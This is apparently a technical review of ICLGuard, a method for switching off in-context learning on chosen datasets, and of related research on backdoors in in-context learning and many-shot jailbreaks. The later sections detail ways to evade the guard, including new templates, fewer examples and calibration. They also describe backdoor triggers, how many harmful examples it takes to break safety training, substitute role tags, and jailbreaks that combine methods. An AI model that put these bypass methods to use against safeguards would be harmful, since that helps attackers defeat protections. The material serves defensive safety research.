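To separate the effects of the losses, Si and colleagues trained four versions of the guard with FP as the target. The changes in accuracy, in points, and in perplexity on Lambada were:

| Losses used | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews | Lambada perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | −52 | −34 | −38 | −67 | +32.1 |
| Disable and maintenance | −49 | −49 | −9 | −29 | −0.1 |
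| Disable and utility | −50 | −32 | −53 | −70 | 0.0 |
| All three | −49 | −13 | −2 | −8 | 0.0 |

The disable loss alone is enough to switch off FP, but it also ruins performance on the other tasks and more than doubles the perplexity on Lambada, from about 28 to 60. On SST-2 it halves the perplexity, from 405 to about 207. This drop is a sign of how much the model has changed, although lower perplexity would normally count as an improvement.

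Adding the utility loss restores the model's performance on plain text but not its in-context learning. The drop on TREC grows from 38 points with the disable loss alone to 53, and the drop on AGnews grows slightly. A developer who checks only perplexity after fine-tuning would therefore miss the damage to in-context learning, because the model predicts ordinary sentences almost exactly as before.

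The maintenance loss restores much of the in-context learning on TREC and AGnews. Even without the utility loss, it also returns perplexity on Lambada to normal, presumably because matching the original posterior on thousands of text prompts constrains text prediction too. The effects of the two losses therefore overlap more than their names suggest. Adding the utility loss to the maintenance loss mainly improves in-context learning, raising scores from 44% to 80% on SST-2 and from 61% to 82% on AGnews.

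Si and colleagues think that the disable and maintenance losses conflict, which would make training unstable. Accuracy on SST-2 did fluctuate from epoch to epoch when they used only those two losses. The utility loss may help by limiting how far the network can change as training reconciles them. When a score fluctuates, its final value depends partly on when training stops, and each row of the table appears to come from a single run. A second run could therefore give a quite different result from the 49-point drop on SST-2.

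An owner who stopped training as soon as the target failed would release a model with more damage than necessary. FP, the target, failed early under every combination of losses, but TREC also fell at first and recovered only after about five epochs.

### Comparison with wrong labels and with preferences

Si and colleagues compared ICLGuard with two standard ways of fine-tuning a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to give one specified answer, produced the wrong-label model described earlier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers and trains the model to prefer one to the other. Developers often use it to bring a model into line with human preferences, because it needs no separate model to score the answers. For a prompt z with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

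L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log q(y⁺|z)/P(y⁺|z) − log q(y⁻|z)/P(y⁻|z) ] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its original answers. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to its starting value, more than it raises that of the rejected one. Si and colleagues used the correct label as the rejected answer and a random wrong label as the preferred one.

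With FP as the target, accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 93 | 70 | 90 |
| ICLGuard | 31 | 80 | 68 | 82 |
| SFT | 21 | 82 | 59 | 26 |
| DPO | 3 | 41 | 43 | 22 |

SFT also damaged the model's performance on plain text, but DPO did not. With DPO, perplexity rose by 0.4 on FP and by 19 on SST-2, and fell slightly on Lambada. However, DPO halved accuracy on SST-2 and left accuracy on AGnews below chance. The version of ICLGuard without a maintenance loss gave a similar result, preserving performance on plain text but not in-context learning.

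DPO's 3% on FP is also less of a success than it looks, because training across many random draws teaches the model to rank the correct label below the other two. To do that reliably, the model probably still has to work out which label is correct.

Si and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning can't do this job and that the maintenance loss is necessary. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because the DPO model, like the SFT model, apparently had no surrogate prompts to show it which behaviour to keep. An owner could easily add some, and for DPO would mark the original model's answer as the preferred one.

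In an independent project on chat models, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a few permitted tasks and to answer "I cannot answer that." to everything else. The training data for both SFT and DPO included examples of the permitted tasks. One experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct permitted six kinds of classification and writing task and forbade mathematics and programming. After SFT, the model refused only 1% of permitted requests and scored 0.46 on them, compared with 0.25 for the same model given only a written instruction to refuse. After DPO, it also refused 1% of permitted requests but scored 0.21. So neither method has to destroy a model's ability to do the tasks its owner wants to keep, at least when the training data include those tasks. Preserving tasks is harder for ICLGuard, which has no data from them.

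In that experiment, SFT was weak on unfamiliar tasks. The SFT model refused 95% of requests for the forbidden tasks it had trained on, but only 28% of requests for tasks in neither list. The DPO model refused 100% and 54%, respectively. With more varied examples of requests to refuse, SFT improved a great deal and became the best method overall.

### Other models, several targets and a smaller module

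Si and colleagues repeated the FP experiment on two more sizes of LLaMA and on two other models of similar size, OPT from Meta and Cerebras-GPT from the chip company Cerebras. Accuracy before and after, in per cent, was:

| Model | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 77 → 51 | 95 → 92 | 80 → 77 | 89 → 85 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80 → 31 | 93 → 80 | 70 → 68 | 90 → 82 |
| LLaMA-30B | 83 → 31 | 95 → 91 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 |
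| OPT-13B | 73 → 17 | 93 → 86 | 56 → 59 | 78 → 30 |
| Cerebras-13B | 55 → 31 | 89 → 81 | 41 → 40 | 77 → 37 |

The guard only partly works on LLaMA-7B, where a user still gets 51% accuracy on a task with three labels. On LLaMA-30B it works with almost no side effects. This is encouraging for larger models, but the evidence comes from three sizes of one model family, with the same settings throughout. Perhaps the 7B model needed stronger training. For Cerebras, Si and colleagues report a fall of 56 points on FP, which does not fit the original accuracy of 55% they give elsewhere. If the 55% is right, the fall was 24 points.

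OPT and Cerebras lose 48 and 40 points on AGnews, even though it was not a forbidden dataset. Si and colleagues call the overall performance comparable to the original, which is plainly wrong for AGnews. They suggest that AGnews resembles the text on which these models trained, citing its low perplexity. But AGnews also has the lowest perplexity of the five datasets in LLaMA-13B, which loses only eight points. FP and AGnews both contain news, so the defence's effect may have spread more from FP to AGnews in OPT and Cerebras. Whatever the cause, a model's owner can't assume that settings which preserve performance on a dataset in one model will preserve it in another.

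One module can enforce several bans. With FP and SST-2 both forbidden on LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to 16% on FP and 41% on SST-2, while TREC and AGnews lost three points each. When AGnews was also forbidden, its accuracy fell to 19%, with FP at 17%, SST-2 still at 41%, and TREC only slightly changed. Both combinations are easier than the single ban in one respect, because the module no longer has to tell FP and SST-2 apart. Difficulty distinguishing them caused much of the unintended accuracy loss under the single ban.

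Prompt tuning worked less well than LoRA. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a few artificial token vectors to attach to the input. With either 8 or 16 vectors, accuracy on FP fell by only 28 points, to 52%, but accuracy on AGnews also fell by 21 or 22 points. Eight vectors of 5,120 numbers each contain about 41,000 trainable values, half as many as LoRA adds to a single matrix. Si and colleagues suggest that AGnews likely suffered because the same vectors are attached to every prompt, forbidden or not.

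### Switching off translation

Classification tasks are easier for a model's owner to block because there is only a short list of words to suppress. Si and colleagues also tried free text by forbidding English-to-German translation, using sentences from the 2019 WMT translation competition. With 16 demonstrations, BLEU on LLaMA-13B fell from 18.24 to 1.26. Scores on the classification tasks stayed within two points of the original, at 82% on FP, 94% on SST-2, 70% on TREC and 89% on AGnews, and perplexity hardly changed. This was an easy test for side effects because translation has little in common with those tasks. Translation into another language would have been a harder test.

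With 16 demonstrations, the guarded model scores lower than the original model did with only an instruction (7.17), so the guard does more than cancel the benefit of the demonstrations. But Si and colleagues do not report the guarded model's score with only the instruction. If it still scored about 7, a user could get a poor translation by leaving out the demonstrations. If it scored about 1, the guard would have removed the model's ability to translate, failing their requirement that the model handle regular prompts as before.

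Training suppresses only the start of each correct translation, so a user who knows a little German could also write the first word and let the model continue. The experiment did not test this.

### Work since ICLGuard

The experiments all use base models from 2022 and 2023, which developers have since replaced. These models continue text and have had no training in conversation or refusal. As of October 2026, ICLGuard appears to have no published replication, direct successor or application to chat models, so its results rest on one group's experiments.

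The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* lists ICLGuard among methods for applicability authorization but does not test it. Its benchmark covers five methods for image classifiers, and all five were fragile when an attacker could fine-tune the model. One attack, TransNTL, raised accuracy on the forbidden domain from 10–25% to 44–64%, using a tenth of the training data from the permitted domain and no images from the forbidden one. Si and colleagues considered only users who write prompts, but attacks like this could matter for ICLGuard if an owner let customers fine-tune the guarded model, as many services do with other models.

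Yunis and colleagues did the closest work on chat models, also using LoRA modules. Besides SFT and DPO, they adapted Circuit Breakers, whose two losses resemble ICLGuard's. On permitted requests, it keeps the model's internal representations close to the original, much as the utility loss does. On forbidden requests, it turns the representations at right angles to the original ones, instead of editing the posterior. In the experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model trained with Circuit Breakers refused every request for the forbidden tasks and 79% of requests for unfamiliar ones. The method also withstood adversarial prompts better than SFT or DPO, though it was difficult to tune.

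Yunis and colleagues found that SFT and DPO changed the model's representations only near the end of the prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout, which they suggest leaves an attacker fewer ways to bypass the defence. ICLGuard's disable loss also acts only on the final position. If it changes the model in the same way as SFT, the guarded model may be more sensitive to how a prompt ends than to the forbidden sentences inside it. Nobody has tested this by examining a guarded model's representations.

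A chat model that refuses would not necessarily meet ICLGuard's standard, either. Yunis and colleagues counted refusals in the model's text, but a user who can see the model's probabilities for each label could still rank the labels even when the model refuses. This may not matter for a chat service that returns only text. Yunis and colleagues' models also work from a list of permitted tasks, which suits a shopping assistant better than a general-purpose model.

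Two other recent papers describe ways to restrict language models, but neither switches off in-context learning for a chosen dataset. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to check a user's permissions as part of its reasoning before it answers, so the same request can succeed for one user and fail for another. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) deals with harmful demonstrations in prompts to chat models, where the developer wants to block a kind of behaviour on any data.

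## Changing the template, labels and number of examples against a guarded model

A user who finds that a guarded model fails on forbidden data can rewrite the prompt. Si and colleagues call this an adaptive attack and tested it with the financial news dataset FP as the forbidden data. They changed the template, the label set or the number of demonstrations, one at a time, and kept the other two as they were in training. With the owner's format, the original LLaMA-13B scores 80% and the guarded model 31%. An attack succeeds to the extent that it closes this 49-point gap.

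### New wording around the same labels

The owner's template put "Label:" between each sentence and its answer. Si and colleagues took three replacements from Pan and colleagues: "Sentiment:", "The sentiment is" and "The sentiment of the text is". None appeared in training and, unlike "Label:", all three name the task.

The template "The sentiment is" worked best for the attacker, with an accuracy of 46%. Measured from 80%, accuracy fell by more than 40 points with "Sentiment:", to below 40%, and by more than 60 points with "The sentiment of the text is", to below 20%.

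Two of the three templates restored little or none of the accuracy, so the guard responds to more than the word "Label:". If it depended on that word alone, all three would have restored most of the accuracy. This result favours ICLGuard because its disable loss acts only on the last position in the prompt, and a new template changes the words just before that position.

The results follow no obvious pattern, though. "The sentiment is" and "The sentiment of the text is" differ by only three words and mean the same thing, but their scores are more than 26 points apart. A model's owner could hardly have predicted which of the two would weaken the defence.

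### Labels that overlap with the old ones

Si and colleagues replaced the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive" with "terrible", "neutral" and "good". Accuracy fell from 31% to 17%, and they conclude that switching labels does not undermine the guard.

The test supports a narrower conclusion than that, because "neutral" belongs to both label sets. When a user ranks the new labels, the model may hardly ever choose "neutral", since training suppressed that word and the owner never targeted the other two.

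The meaning of the 17% score then depends on how many of the 100 test sentences are neutral. If 60 are neutral, a model that never answered "neutral" and guessed between the other two labels would score about 20%, close to the measured figure. If 75 are neutral, 17 correct answers out of the remaining 25 would be better than guessing, so the model could still tell good news from bad. In that case the user would only have to replace "neutral" with a word the owner had not listed, such as "mixed".

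It's also possible that the new labels are worse. "Terrible" and "good" suit film reviews better than company results, so the original model may have done less well with them too.

### Fewer examples

Instead of the 16 demonstrations used in training, Si and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 32, and four helped the attacker most, raising accuracy to 52%. They write that reducing the number "marginally weakens" the guard. A simple ratio gives a better idea of the size of the effect:

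share recovered = (accuracy with the new prompt − 31) / (80 − 31)

| Change to the owner's prompt | Accuracy of the guarded model (%) | Points regained | Share of the 49 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| Template "The sentiment is" | 46 | 15 | 31% |
| Labels "terrible", "neutral", "good" | 17 | −14 | none |
| Four demonstrations | 52 | 21 | 43% |

A user who deletes twelve examples recovers more than two fifths of the performance lost to the guard. With 100 test sentences, this 21-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

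The shares are approximate because they rely on the original model's score with the owner's format, which was 80%. A four-example prompt should instead be compared with the original model's score on that same prompt. Si and colleagues plot this score for every prompt they tried, but 80% is the only one they give as a number. The accuracy labels on their charts stop at 80%, so the original model can't have scored much higher than that with any prompt, though it may have scored lower. If it scored 70% with four examples, the user would have recovered 21 points out of 39, or 54%. The estimate of 43% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

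### Why short prompts might weaken the guard

One possible reason is that short prompts lie outside the training distribution, the range of prompts used in training. The guarded model was trained to fail after 16 demonstrations and to behave normally on plain sentences with none, but it was never trained on a prompt with four. If it treats such a prompt as something between the two, the guard will be only partly effective.

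Si and colleagues mention a weakness only for shorter prompts, although a prompt with 32 demonstrations is also unfamiliar and should help the attacker too if unfamiliarity alone explained the weakness. Longer prompts may not have this effect because their last 16 examples look just like a training prompt, which a prompt with four examples is too short to contain.

Another hypothesis is that the user loses very little by deleting examples. For a familiar task like judging sentiment, the model may need examples only to recognise the task, an ability that hardly improved beyond eight examples in tests by Pan and colleagues. If four are nearly enough to identify the task, the user can delete the rest and keep most of the benefit.

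These explanations are compatible, since one concerns the strength of the guard and the other the effort required of the attacker. There is no direct evidence for either from a guarded model. Shuffling the labels among the four demonstrations would be an easy way to test the recognition hypothesis. If accuracy stayed near 52%, the model would be recognising the task and ignoring which label is paired with which input. To test the other explanation, an owner could train on prompts with one to 32 demonstrations and see whether the weakness at four disappears.

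### Backdoors meant to survive any prompt

Like a model owner who uses ICLGuard, a malicious provider who plants a backdoor in a model cannot know how customers will phrase their prompts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, describe a prompt by three choices that the customer makes: the examples, the words that stand for the labels, and the format that joins them. Si and colleagues changed these same variables in their attacks.

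For sentiment, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned models on film reviews in a single format, "Review: … Sentiment: …", with the labels "Negative" and "Positive". Some of the reviews contained the trigger and carried the provider's chosen label whatever they said. The training minimised

L = −log f(y | x) + λ‖θ′ − θ‖₂

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the training label, θ′ the new weights and θ the original ones. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily.

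They then tested 12 unseen combinations of wording and labels, with four demonstrations in each prompt. In some, the model had to say whether a friend should see the film, answering "yes" or "no", and in others it had to give "0" or "5" stars. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the backdoor succeeded on more than 90% of triggered reviews with each of the 12 combinations. In two smaller models, its success varied more from prompt to prompt.

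This complicates the idea that unfamiliar prompts weaken trained behaviour. According to the formula, the model trained on single reviews without demonstrations, yet the backdoor still worked when four demonstrations came before the review. The backdoor also carried over from the label "Negative" to "bad", "no" and "0", so fine-tuning on one set of labels can affect other labels with similar meanings. A similar effect may have contributed to the 17% in ICLGuard's label test. The parallel is loose because a backdoor teaches the model a specific answer that has an equivalent in every label set, whereas a soft distorted label only teaches it to avoid certain words.

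The other tasks had one unseen prompt each, and the results were less consistent. The share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor succeeded, in per cent, was:

| Task | Number of labels | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 48 | 99 | 100 |
| AGnews (news topics) | 4 | 62 | 90 | 59 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 59 | 37 | 100 |
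| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 14 | 2 | 9 | 81 |

Larger models usually did better, but on AGnews the largest did worst. GPT-J's sentiment result is close to a best case, so a model owner should not expect the same on every task.

The behaviour that transferred so well also had large side effects. After training on film reviews, GPT-J lost 22 points on AGnews, and its BLEU score for German-to-English translation fell from 28.5 to 11.8. ICLGuard did much less damage to LLaMA-13B. A behaviour that spreads easily to new prompts may also spread to new tasks, so making a guard more robust could make it less precise. This comparison cannot settle the matter because the two methods differ in too many ways. For instance, Kandpal and colleagues changed the model's own weights, while ICLGuard trains a small module.

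When the training objective lacked the term that keeps the weights close to the original, the backdoor still worked in the training format but not always in new ones. Si and colleagues report the contribution of each of their losses only for the owner's format, so it is unclear whether the maintenance and utility losses help or hurt with an unfamiliar template.

A backdoor has two advantages over a guard. First, the trigger appears in every input the backdoor is meant to affect, so the model has a fixed cue however the rest of the prompt changes, while ICLGuard's module has to recognise financial news from its content. Second, the victim can't see the backdoor working without knowing the trigger. Kandpal and colleagues found that the prompts with the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs were also among those where the backdoor was strongest, so a customer who looks for a more accurate prompt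 tends to end up with a stronger backdoor. By contrast, a malicious user of a model guarded by ICLGuard needs only a few dozen labelled sentences to tell whether a prompt gets past the guard.

Customers who knew the trigger could weaken the backdoor by inserting it into their demonstrations and leaving the correct labels in place. The backdoor succeeded less often as they did this to more of the examples, and its success rate fell further in smaller models, which suggests that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. ICLGuard already trains the model to resist correct demonstrations, because its shadow prompts contain many of them. If larger guarded models also rely more on their training, a guarded 30B model might withstand new prompts better than the 13B model, but Si and colleagues report no adaptive tests on the 30B model.

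### A habit tied to one format

Developers sometimes unintentionally train a model to react to a prompt's format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced such habits to small groups of similar examples in the data used to turn a base model into an assistant. In one case, the published training data for Ai2's assistant Tülu 3 includes around 250 examples that teach it to reject false premises in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true premises in questions with the same format, and would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

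Murray and colleagues then placed other exchanges between a user and the assistant before these questions. They tried exchanges in which the assistant accepted true facts, ones in which it rejected the user's claim, and unrelated ones. All three kinds made mistaken rejections less frequent than they were with no added context. Even after ten examples of rejection, the model made the mistake less often than after one example of a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the added text moved the prompt away from the training distribution, because the model had learned to reject this kind of question when it appeared alone but not when it followed other text.

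In both Tülu 3 and ICLGuard, the trained behaviour weakened as prompts moved away from the training format. This happened when context was added for Tülu 3, which learned the behaviour from prompts without any, and when examples were removed for ICLGuard, whose module was trained on prompts with 16. The backdoors are the exception, perhaps because their training concentrated more on the behaviour. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned specifically on triggered and ordinary reviews, whereas only 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples taught the behaviour. ICLGuard's training is concentrated too, but its behaviour isn't tied to a trigger word.

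Small changes of wording can matter as much as added context. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, often denied that simple sums were correct. They asked it about 60 versions of one such question, 20 times each. It answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in the results. The gap between ICLGuard's two nearly identical templates looks like a milder case of the same sensitivity to wording.

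Most rewordings made less difference. In a larger test, the researchers rewrote each of 45 failing prompts in 20 ways, for several models and types of failure, and the average failure rate fell only slightly. A guard might likewise work about as well against a typical new template, but an attacker can keep trying templates until an unusual one works, so an average over rewordings overstates the protection. This also applies to reformatted many-shot jailbreaks.

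### Whether 52% is too low to use

Si and colleagues are not concerned about the accuracy that their attacks recover, because they consider it too low for an attacker to use. However, when the guarded LLaMA-7B scored nearly the same with the owner's format (51%), they described this as a weaker ability to switch off in-context learning.

Their argument is reasonable for decisions about single texts, because a model that gets almost half its answers wrong is unreliable on any one sentence. If more than 52% of the sentences share one label, a user would be right more often by always choosing that label.

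Many users want totals, however. Somebody studying a political group's tweets may care only about the share that are positive. Suppose the guarded model labels 52% of each class correctly and splits its errors evenly, so that each wrong label gets 24%. If p is the true share of positive tweets, the model will call

0.24 + 0.28p

of them positive. For a group whose tweets are 60% positive, that gives 40.8%, and for one at 40% it gives 35.2%. With 10,000 tweets from each group, a gap of 5.6 points is far larger than random error. The user can also work backwards from the observed share to p. Real errors won't be so even, but a user with some labelled tweets can measure how often the model confuses each pair of labels and correct for that.

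Repeated questions could also help with single texts. A user could ask about the same sentence with several different sets of demonstrations and take the most common answer. If the errors were spread as evenly as before and the answers were independent, five prompts would raise accuracy from 52% to about 65%, and 25 prompts to about 90%. The true gain will be smaller because the answers come from the same weights and will tend to share their mistakes. The published tests don't measure how much smaller.

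### Attacks left untested

Si and colleagues never put "The sentiment is" and four demonstrations in the same prompt, though each raised accuracy on its own. If the gains added up, accuracy would reach 31 + 15 + 21 = 67%, which is 73% of the way back to the original score. The gains may well overlap, since both changes could work by making the prompt look less like a training prompt. But a prompt that is unfamiliar in two ways might weaken the guard enough to push accuracy above 67%.

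They also tried only three new templates, while Kandpal and colleagues used 12 for sentiment alone. A real attacker could write hundreds, score each on a small labelled sample and keep the best. An attacker would also keep the demonstrations that work best on the guarded model, whereas Si and colleagues kept the random draw with the highest accuracy, presumably on the original model.

No test used entirely new labels. A user could call the three classes "A", "B" and "C", none of which the owner suppressed, and use the demonstrations to show what they mean. Pan and colleagues found that letters and numbers worked better than symbols as arbitrary labels, perhaps because they appear more often in pretraining data. The owner may have some protection, because learning arbitrary labels takes more demonstrations and the guard seems to be weakest when there are few.

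Another gap is that none of the four templates explains the task. Each consists of a sentence and a short phrase before the label. Kandpal and colleagues began some of their prompts with an instruction to classify the text and a list of the possible answers. Such an instruction could help a guarded model identify the task with very few examples or none. Blocking it would be awkward for the owner, who has promised that ordinary prompts will work as before.

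Finally, the attacker could adjust the probabilities the model gives each label. Models often favour one label whatever the input, and Kandpal and colleagues corrected for this with an existing method called calibration. In its simplest form, the user replaces the test sentence with text with no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. The user then divides the probabilities for a real sentence by these values and picks the label with the highest ratio.

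Suppose the guarded model responds to "Orders doubled in the spring" as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Probability after the sentence | Probability after "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| neutral | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| negative | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The plain ranking gives "neutral", which is wrong, but the ratios give "positive". Calibration works here because the guard has lowered "positive" by about the same factor for every input, and dividing by the "N/A" value cancels that factor. It would fail if the guard had changed the ranking differently for each sentence. Si and colleagues count only whether the top-ranked label is correct, so their accuracy figures don't show which kind of change the guard has made. Anyone who can read the posterior could check with one extra query for each set of demonstrations.

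## How the number and form of harmful examples change an attack

An attacker did best against ICLGuard by deleting examples from the prompt. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker instead adds examples until the model answers a harmful question that it would refuse without them. The attacker also chooses the examples' format and topics, and which other tricks to combine them with. Most published measurements come from chat models released in 2023 and 2024.

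### The first attacks with a few examples

In 2023, context windows had room for only a handful of examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, took 20 requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and paired them with compliant answers that they had drawn out of a weakly protected model. They then put between one and 20 of these pairs before a new request. The attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack prompts that a judge counts as having drawn out the forbidden behaviour, was as follows, in per cent:

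| Examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

The gaps mark prompts that were too long for the smaller models' context windows of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 complied with almost no requests after five examples, but with nearly half after ten. The examples came from the same dataset as the test requests, which may have helped the attack. On HarmBench, a separate dataset, 20 examples raised GPT-4's compliance rate from 11% to 65%.

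Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating a model as a mixture of two sources of answers, one harmful and one safe. Safety training makes the weight λ of the harmful source very small. Each harmful example is likelier to have come from the harmful source, so reading it shifts the odds towards that source by a factor of at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how different the two sources are. The following number of examples is enough to bring the model's risk within ε of the harmful source's:

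k = (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Because λ appears inside a logarithm, safety training adds little protection. With Δ = 1, if training makes the harmful source 1,000 times rarer, the attacker needs only about seven more examples.

The theory predicts that each added example multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a similar factor, but GPT-4's results only partly fit. Its odds rose at least 50-fold between five and ten examples, about fourfold between ten and 15, and barely at all after that, possibly because the results average easy and hard requests together. Once the easy requests have all succeeded, the overall rate climbs slowly even if the theory is right about each request.

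Base models need even fewer examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, risk scores levelled off at three examples, presumably because a model with no safety training has no refusals to overcome. The examples mainly show the model what a good answer looks like, so their quality matters. LLaMA2-7B averaged 4.30 out of 5 with detailed examples and 3.75 with simple ones. Drawing all the examples from one category of harm instead of several lowered the average to 4.14, mostly because the answers were less thorough.

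### A law for the number of examples

Longer context windows allowed Anil and colleagues to use hundreds of examples instead of a handful. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples but succeeded consistently with 256, for requests about violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts they tried. They also used yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful answers. That figure does not carry over to other tasks, and 128 yes/no exchanges make a much shorter prompt than 128 full answers would.

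A success rate can't show whether an attack has gone from a one-in-a-million chance to one in a thousand, since both look like zero in a normal test. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the more probable the model finds a given harmful answer:

NLL = average of −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

Here q* is the attacker's question, a* is a harmful answer to it, and the pairs qᵢ, aᵢ are the n examples. They found that the NLL follows a power law:

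NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

If K is zero, then log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line starts at n = 1, where the NLL equals C, because the formula has no value at n = 0. α sets how steeply the line falls as the attacker adds examples. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never reaches.

Suppose that K is zero and the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 1, which for a single answer means a probability of about 37%. Solving for n gives n = C^(1/α). With invented values:

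| Case | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0.5 | 4² = 16 |
| Intercept doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 8² = 64 |
| Slope halved | 4 | 0.25 | 4⁴ = 256 |

Doubling C multiplies the required number of examples by four here, so a context window four times as long cancels the benefit to the defender. Halving α squares the number. A slope of zero would stop the attack at any length, so it matters that the training Anil and colleagues tried as a defence mostly raised the intercept. Raising the floor, K, could also stop the attack. With K = 0.5, the original attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16, and with K at 1 or above no number is enough.

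The threshold of 1 makes sense for yes/no questions but not for long answers. The NLL of a written answer sums the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, and for the questions about regulated goods it was around 500. A drop from 510 to 500 makes that exact text about 22,000 times likelier, yet the model will still almost never produce it word for word. Because the model may produce some other harmful answer, the NLL of free text has to be compared with that of the answers the model actually writes. K is also harder to interpret for free text. A high floor need not mean that the model is safe, because even a fully compliant model could word its answer in many ways.

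### How far the law extends

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six harmless question-answering datasets, covering subjects from logic to trivia. They also derived power laws from a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, the copying mechanism often used to explain in-context learning.

However, more examples do not always improve performance on harmless tasks. *AdapShot* (2026), which describes a method for choosing the number of examples automatically, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 86% of the time with about 60 examples and 68% of the time with 256. A one-billion-parameter model scored 69% on simple science questions with no examples and 18% with 128. These scores measure finished answers, which can get worse for reasons that a power law in the NLL does not describe, such as a small model handling a long prompt poorly.

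Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models learned faster from harmful examples. Their slopes were steeper, and they generally needed fewer examples. In the invented case above, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number of examples needed from 256 to 16. Anil and colleagues find this especially worrying because the largest models are potentially the most harmful. Their evidence comes from one family, and Wang and colleagues saw no such trend in base models, where LLaMA2 scored 4.30, 4.15 and 4.20 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues measured the quality of answers after the scores had levelled off, when a difference in learning speed would no longer be visible.

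### Changing the format and the topic

A many-shot prompt repeats the role tags, which mark text in a chat model's input as the user's or the assistant's. A developer could scan for this repetition, so Anil and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid the usual tags. They swapped the user's tag with the assistant's, translated both into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In each case the examples showed the assistant insulting the user.

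The changes moved the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope. They seemed to help the attacker, possibly because the safety training had not included such formats. Over the course of the prompt, the models' internal representations of the substitute tags also came to resemble those of the real ones. A filter that looks only for the standard tags would therefore do little to stop an attacker who has room for a long prompt.

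The choice of topic matters most to attackers who lack the knowledge they seek. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, cannot fill a prompt with correct answers about biological weapons. Anil and colleagues simulated this situation by asking Claude 2.0 questions about deception after examples on other topics. Examples only about discrimination did not work, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Most of the other categories they tried showed the same pattern.

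The model seems to generalise from varied examples to answering harmful questions of any kind, but from narrow examples only to questions of the same kind. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might serve as a "universal" jailbreak, which would let attackers prepare one prompt and change only the last question.

### Combining the attack with other jailbreaks

An attacker can also add a second jailbreak to every example. Anil and colleagues first tried a method that exploits the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. It made harmful answers more frequent at every prompt length they tested. If a method like this halved C from 4 to 2 in the worked example, the attacker would need 4 examples instead of 16.

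The other method was an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker with access to a model's weights optimises to make the model comply. The suffix had a large effect on a question with no examples before it but a much smaller effect in long prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix works only at a particular position in the text, and each added example shifts its position. They did not try optimising a suffix for a many-shot prompt.

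Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, instead changed the examples themselves. They made the invented user express approval before asking the next question. They also included exchanges in which the assistant refuses, the user objects and the assistant then complies. Finally, an automated search looked for the most effective mix of topics for each model and each kind of target question. On AdvBench, success rates for the plain attack and the modified one were as follows, in per cent:

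| Model | 8 examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 / 20 | 16 / 43 | 32 / 61 | 45 / 74 | 42 / 58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 / 5 | 7 / 7 | 9 / 12 | 11 / 13 | 11 / 16 |
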